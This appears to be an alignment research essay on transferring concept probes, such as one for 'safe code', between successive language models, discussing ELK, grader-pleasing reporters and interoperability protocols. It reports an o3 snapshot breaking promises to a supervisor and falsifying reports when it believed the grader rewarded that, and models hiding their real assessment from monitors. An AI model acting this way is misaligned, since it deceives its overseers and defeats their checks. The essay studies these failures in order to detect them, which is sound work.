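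The platonic representation hypothesis also makes a claim about meaning, that neural networks are converging on a model of reality. Landau and Keren accept that models may come to share useful structure, but deny that this alone shows they are recovering the structure of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Kernels record only relations between representations, and in the proof by Huh and colleagues the networks converge on a table of how often observations occur together, which does not require an ideal reality behind it.

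The paper offers a different reading, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members share overlapping resemblances rather than one essence. Pictures and words match because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. Models therefore learn a snapshot of human practice, and that practice changes. If programmers discover a new kind of attack after one model is trained but before its successor is, "safe code" may mean something different in the successor's training text.

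Models may also agree partly because people selected their data. People chose what to photograph, measure and write about, mostly at the scale of everyday life, and they designed the instruments. Adding more datasets widens this selection but doesn't remove it. Data from every scale also might not fit into a single set of concepts. For example, Einstein's physics agrees closely with Newton's about everyday objects, but in Einstein's the mass of a system generally isn't the sum of the masses of its parts, as it is in Newton's.

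These arguments weaken the claim that any capable system must arrive at the same concepts. They weaken the developers' plan less, because it only requires that two models trained on largely the same human-produced data agree about code.

### What shared causes and successful use can settle

By 1998 Churchland held that the meaning of a point in activation space depends on both its position among other points and its causal connections to the outside world. Success in using a concept also limits what that concept could be. A model that confused reviewers' approval with safety would tend to write code that reviewers like but attackers can break. If two models both write code that survives serious attacks, each probably has some internal state that tracks flaws.

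Shea's 2003 account also gives a reason to reject strange disjunctive meanings such as "dog, or horse in bad light". On this account, a cluster represents the property that explains why the network succeeds at its task, and that disjunction is a poor explanation of success at recognising dogs. For most everyday concepts, shared inputs, shared causes and successful use probably settle the meaning well enough for engineering purposes.

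This reply is less convincing for the concept of truth. "Widely believed" is an ordinary property, not a strange disjunction, and it explains a model's success as well as truth does wherever training rewards agreement with people. Shea's argument also assumes that the two networks give the same outputs, but a successor gives different outputs on the hard problems it was built to solve.

### An experiment to separate truth from belief

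To find out which concept a translated probe reads, the developers need cases in which people are wrong. For code, they could proceed as follows:

1. Collect new programs whose safety does not depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers can plant flaws in some and prove that others meet a precise definition of safety.
2. Ask skilled reviewers, who don't know the answers, to judge the programs. Keep equal numbers of programs like A, B, C and D.
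3. Check that the successor can recognise the planted flaws, for example by asking it to write attacks and running them. Otherwise, a wrong reading might only reflect the successor's ignorance.
4. Fit the map on other code, and apply the old probe without retraining it.
5. Compare its scores on safe programs that reviewers rejected with its scores on flawed programs that they approved.

If the probe reads safety, the safe program should score higher in nearly every pair, giving an AUC close to 1. If it reads approval, the AUC should be close to 0. If it reads "safe or approved", the AUC should be about 0.5, and both groups should score about as high as programs that are safe and approved.

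The researchers should then change the successor's activations along the probe's direction and watch what the model does. If the direction represents safety, the change should affect whether the model tries to repair the code. If it represents approval, the change should mainly affect the model's predictions of what reviewers will decide. A similar test for statements could use calculations that nobody has done before and whose answers experts would guess wrong.

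Such tests can separate truth from what reviewers or experts currently believe, but not from what the researchers would conclude, because the researchers must know the answers to score the test.

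## From shared concepts to truthful reports across generations

The developers with the code probe can now make their best case for carrying it over. They trust it on the older model, even for code that no reviewer can judge. Their argument has four premises:

1. The successor has the older model's concept of safe code.
2. A map fitted on programs that people can check matches the two models' versions of the concept.
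3. The map stays correct on programs that nobody can check.
4. What the successor says about code safety follows the concept.

Developers who only want to use the translated probe need just the first three premises. If they want to ask the successor questions in words and believe its answers, they need all four. If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is only about 66%.

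### Matching the concept where people can check

The first premise is plausible for familiar kinds of flaw, which show up often in the text that both models learn from. It is much less plausible for subtle flaws. A successful translation would be evidence for the premise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits its maps without using the texts about the concept, so a transferred direction would fail if the two models did not already represent the concept in corresponding ways.

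The developers also have the older model, which reviewers lack. Fitting a map needs no labels, so they can run both models on code that nobody has judged. If one of those programs contains a backdoor that every reviewer would miss but the older model's state reflects, including it helps to separate safety from reviewers' approval in the map, even though the developers don't know which program it is. They can also compare the old probe's scores on the older model with the translated probe's scores on the successor, and investigate the programs where the scores diverge.

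This extends the check from code that reviewers can judge to code that the older model can judge, but it does not cover flaws that only the successor recognises. Programs with hidden flaws may also be so rare in the collection that they barely influence the map.

### Why checkable code cannot settle the matter

Christiano and colleagues argue that training a reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence does not ensure that it will stay honest on harder ones. A direct translator, which reports the model's own state, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, would both answer the training questions correctly. They would have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to expect one rather than the other. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

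The same problem affects a probe. Suppose again that the successor has one number for safety, s, and one for reviewers' approval, a, each either 1 or −1. On all the code that people can check, s = a. A probe that computes

αs + (1 − α)a

therefore gives the right score for every value of α. For a hidden backdoor, s is −1 and a is 1, so the score is 1 − 2α. That is −1 if the probe reads only safety (α = 1) and 1 if it reads only approval (α = 0).

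Common methods of fitting a probe don't separate safety from approval. Taking the difference between the average safe program and the average unsafe one weights safety and approval equally, so a hidden backdoor, which is unsafe but approved, scores exactly zero. If the successor represents approval more strongly than safety, the probe classifies the backdoor as safe. For the same reason, a truth probe trained only on "larger than" statements can end up tracking the order of the numbers instead of truth.

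Better labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider letting the person who sets up a situation also label it. Someone who plants a flaw in a program knows where it is, while a reviewer may look for other kinds of flaw and miss it. A reporter that imitated ordinary reviewers would get such programs wrong, but one that imitated an ideal reviewer, who checks for every flaw a person could think of, would get them right. It would still miss an attack that relies on something people don't know, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory.

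*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. In the paper's main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The theorem doesn't establish how likely an honest agent is, and it doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal state, as a translated probe does.

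### What convergence adds

Checkable data can't separate the two reporters, so something else has to favour the direct translator. One candidate is simplicity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about code, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the AI's own model. Christiano and colleagues argue that this advantage may disappear as AI models grow. If a model's concepts are many levels of abstraction away from human ones, the translation gets longer while the human reasoning that a simulator must copy stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

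Convergence would weaken that reply. If the successor represents code safety along a single direction, as the older model does, the translation needs only one list of weights, however large the successor is. A simple map is also less likely to fit the checkable programs by accident. The developers would then have some reason to expect a rotation fitted on ordinary code to work on unusual code.

However, convergence applies to approval as well as to safety. Reviewers' opinions are common in training text, so the successor probably has a direction for them too. If it does, a human simulator can read the reviewers' likely opinion from that direction instead of modeling human reasoning itself, which makes it as simple as the truthful reporter. Only programs on which safety and approval differ can separate the two reporters, so it matters a great deal whether the older model can register some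 of those programs.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is close to the developers' plan. Researchers would train a series of gradually stronger models, each with its own reporter, and favor simple changes from one reporter to the next. For the weakest model, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. For each later model, slightly adjusting the previous direct translator should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator.

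The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for this idea but also gave a counterexample, in which a model gains a second, unrelated way of making predictions. For example, a successor that found flaws by recognising patterns in source code might also start simulating what a program does when it runs. The reporter would need a new translation for the simulated results, even while these had little effect on the model's predictions. Adding a human simulator for those cases might be easier, and the finished reporter could then answer honestly about flaws found the old way but repeat reviewers' opinions about the rest. Developers who tested it mainly on the older kinds of flaw would not notice the problem.

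### Having a concept and reporting it

Two models with similar representations may still differ in what they are disposed to say, just as an honest witness and a liar can have the same concept of theft. A translated probe avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the successor says. If the first three premises hold, the developers can use the probe to catch false answers. But they can't build a separate probe for every question they might want to ask.

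Dispositions can change a great deal within a single training run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know how far the model did what it believed its grader rewarded. (The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training.) An honest model and a grader-pleasing one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs:

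1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They wrote a matching set in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. They took an early snapshot and a late one, and trained one copy of each on the first set and another copy of each on the second.
4. They gave all four copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish only by using it.

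The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened from the early to the late snapshot in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers also tested all four snapshots on harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Choices among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later snapshots had absorbed the documents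 better, and found none that accounted for the results.

The researchers argue that any capable model has strong reason to represent users, graders and developers, so they expected their documents to match concepts the model already had. They did not compare the snapshots' representations, but two snapshots from the same training run are about as likely to share concepts as any two models can be. Even so, the later snapshot behaved very differently when its beliefs about the grader changed.

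A successor that gives whatever answers it predicts the grader will reward would act like a human simulator when people do the grading. Developers might detect this tendency by carrying over a probe for the concept of a grader along with the probe for safety. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

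### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones, and this might pass on a disposition to be honest. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd way that traits can pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on only the numbers. The student sometimes answers that it loves cats when asked for its favourite animal.

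Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student started from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the two models had in common. The table covers Pythia 160M, a small language model, and its variants. It gives the share of students that assigned the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among those students.

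| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data but not starting values | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary in this setting, but it makes the effect much stronger. A preference for one animal passes only weakly between models that started differently, even though all these models have learned about the same animals from similar text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the effect on unrelated text, such as numbers, depends on model-specific components of the direction that produces the trait. Those components are also the parts of the direction that a map between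 models is least likely to preserve.

Tang and colleagues also tested a richer training signal, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of different sizes. In the four conditions they compared directly, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. Removing the probabilities of animal names in a related test sharply reduced the effect, which shows that much of the signal came from them.

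Developers might use this method to pass on a habit of honest reporting, but the experiments covered only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models. The method could also pass on bad habits. An older model that tends to hide flaws in code might pass that tendency to its successor through text that doesn't mention code.

### When developers translate again and again

A company that replaces its model every few months will have to repeat the translation, and the errors can build up. Write C₀ for the original concept and C₁ to C₅ for its versions in five successive models. The uncertainty left about each version once the next is known can be measured in bits, and these uncertainties add:

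H(C₀ | C₅) ≤ H(C₀ | C₁) + H(C₁ | C₂) + … + H(C₄ | C₅).

This is because someone who knows C₅ could work backwards through the chain, and their total uncertainty about the original would be at most the sum of the uncertainties at each step. In their coin example, Wentworth and Lorell guarantee that the error is at most 0.12 bits. If every translation had that guarantee, the total after five could be as high as 0.6 bits. If half of all programs are safe, whether a program is safe is only one bit of information, so most of it might be lost.

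The sum is a worst case. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, 0.12 bits corresponds to a wrong label for about 1.6% of programs, and 0.6 bits to about 15%. Five independent steps, each with a 1.6% error rate, would produce a total error rate of only about 7.6%, or 0.39 bits.

Real translations may be much less accurate. Suppose each one flips 5% of the labels at random. A label is wrong after n steps if an odd number of steps flipped it, which has a probability of

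(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 2.

The total error is 9.5% after two steps, 20.5% after five and 32.6% after ten. If each step caused errors on different programs, the total after five would be 25%. If the first map lost one kind of flaw and the later maps were perfect, the total would stay at 5%, but every later probe would miss that kind of flaw.

With flexible maps, unlike rotations, distortion can grow with each translation. In the earlier ridge regression example, one translation made a probe depend seven times as much on a text's topic as on its truth. A second translation of the same kind would make that 49 times, and a third about 350 times.

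Training a new probe for each model keeps errors from building up. If each new probe has an error rate of 5%, the fifth is as accurate as the first. But the labels cover only code that people can check, so every new probe might detect whether people would approve of the code instead of whether it is safe, and the older model doesn't help prevent this.

The developers could instead keep the original model and fit a direct map between it and each successor. This replaces five translations with one, but each successor will differ more from the original than the last did. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) similarly translates between each model and one shared concept space. Steering vectors carried over with a rotation scored 5.6 points lower, averaged across layers, than vectors computed in the model itself.

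The best plan is probably to train a new probe where trustworthy labels exist and also keep one translated directly from the original. The two probes can have different weaknesses, so programs they disagree on are worth checking more closely. But if both detect approval rather than truth, they will agree and both be wrong.

### Training successors to stay compatible

The developers could train each successor to keep certain concepts in an agreed form instead of waiting for similar concepts to emerge. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes this approach. Before training begins, a published protocol specifies the point in the computation where models exchange a set of numbers, called a packet, and the packet's format. It also specifies what the numbers mean and what a receiving model must be able to do with them. Everything else about the model stays private. Researchers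 had already trained image networks to keep compatible features, and Bagheri's main addition is the explicit specification.

In one experiment, small networks learned to look up the value that belongs to a key, passing the information through a packet of four numbers. Four networks trained only on this task, and four also trained to give the packet an agreed meaning. All eight performed the task perfectly. When Bagheri put one network's packet into another without any map, the networks with the agreed meaning were right every time, while the others were right 36% of the time. In further experiments, networks trained later, including some with a different architecture, could also exchange packets with earlier ones.

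The protocol only helps the concepts it defines carry over between networks. In another test, each network had to track four properties, three of which the protocol defined. Those three carried over between networks with 95% accuracy. The fourth carried over with 26% accuracy, about the rate for guessing, although each network had stored the information in its own way. If developers defined "safe code" but didn't think to define "leaks secrets through its running time", they would have no reason to expect the second concept to stay readable.

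Compatibility can also reduce performance. When one kind of image network used packets from another kind instead of its own, its score fell from 0.48 to 0.36, although the second kind's score rose from 0.39 to 0.47 when it used packets from the first. A packet with a correct readout may still not work. When Bagheri changed some packets in ways that barely affected the agreed readout, the receiving networks' prediction error roughly tripled. A successor could therefore show the right value for "safe" while its later layers relied on something else in the packet.

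These were small, controlled tasks whose correct answers were known in advance. Bagheri did not test open-ended concepts, packets designed to deceive, or new versions of a protocol. A protocol for code safety would inevitably need new versions, because programmers keep discovering kinds of attack that change which code counts as safe.

Someone also has to label the training examples for the agreed concept. If reviewers do it, the successor may learn to represent reviewers' approval in the place reserved for safety. The old probe could label code that reviewers can't judge, but then the successor would be trained on the probe's mistakes.

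Training on the readout also makes it a new grader. A successor with the tendency that grew during o3's training could learn to put the value the grader rewards in the packet and keep its own assessment elsewhere. The developers should therefore keep at least one translated probe out of training and use it only to test whether the agreed readout still matches what the successor represents.
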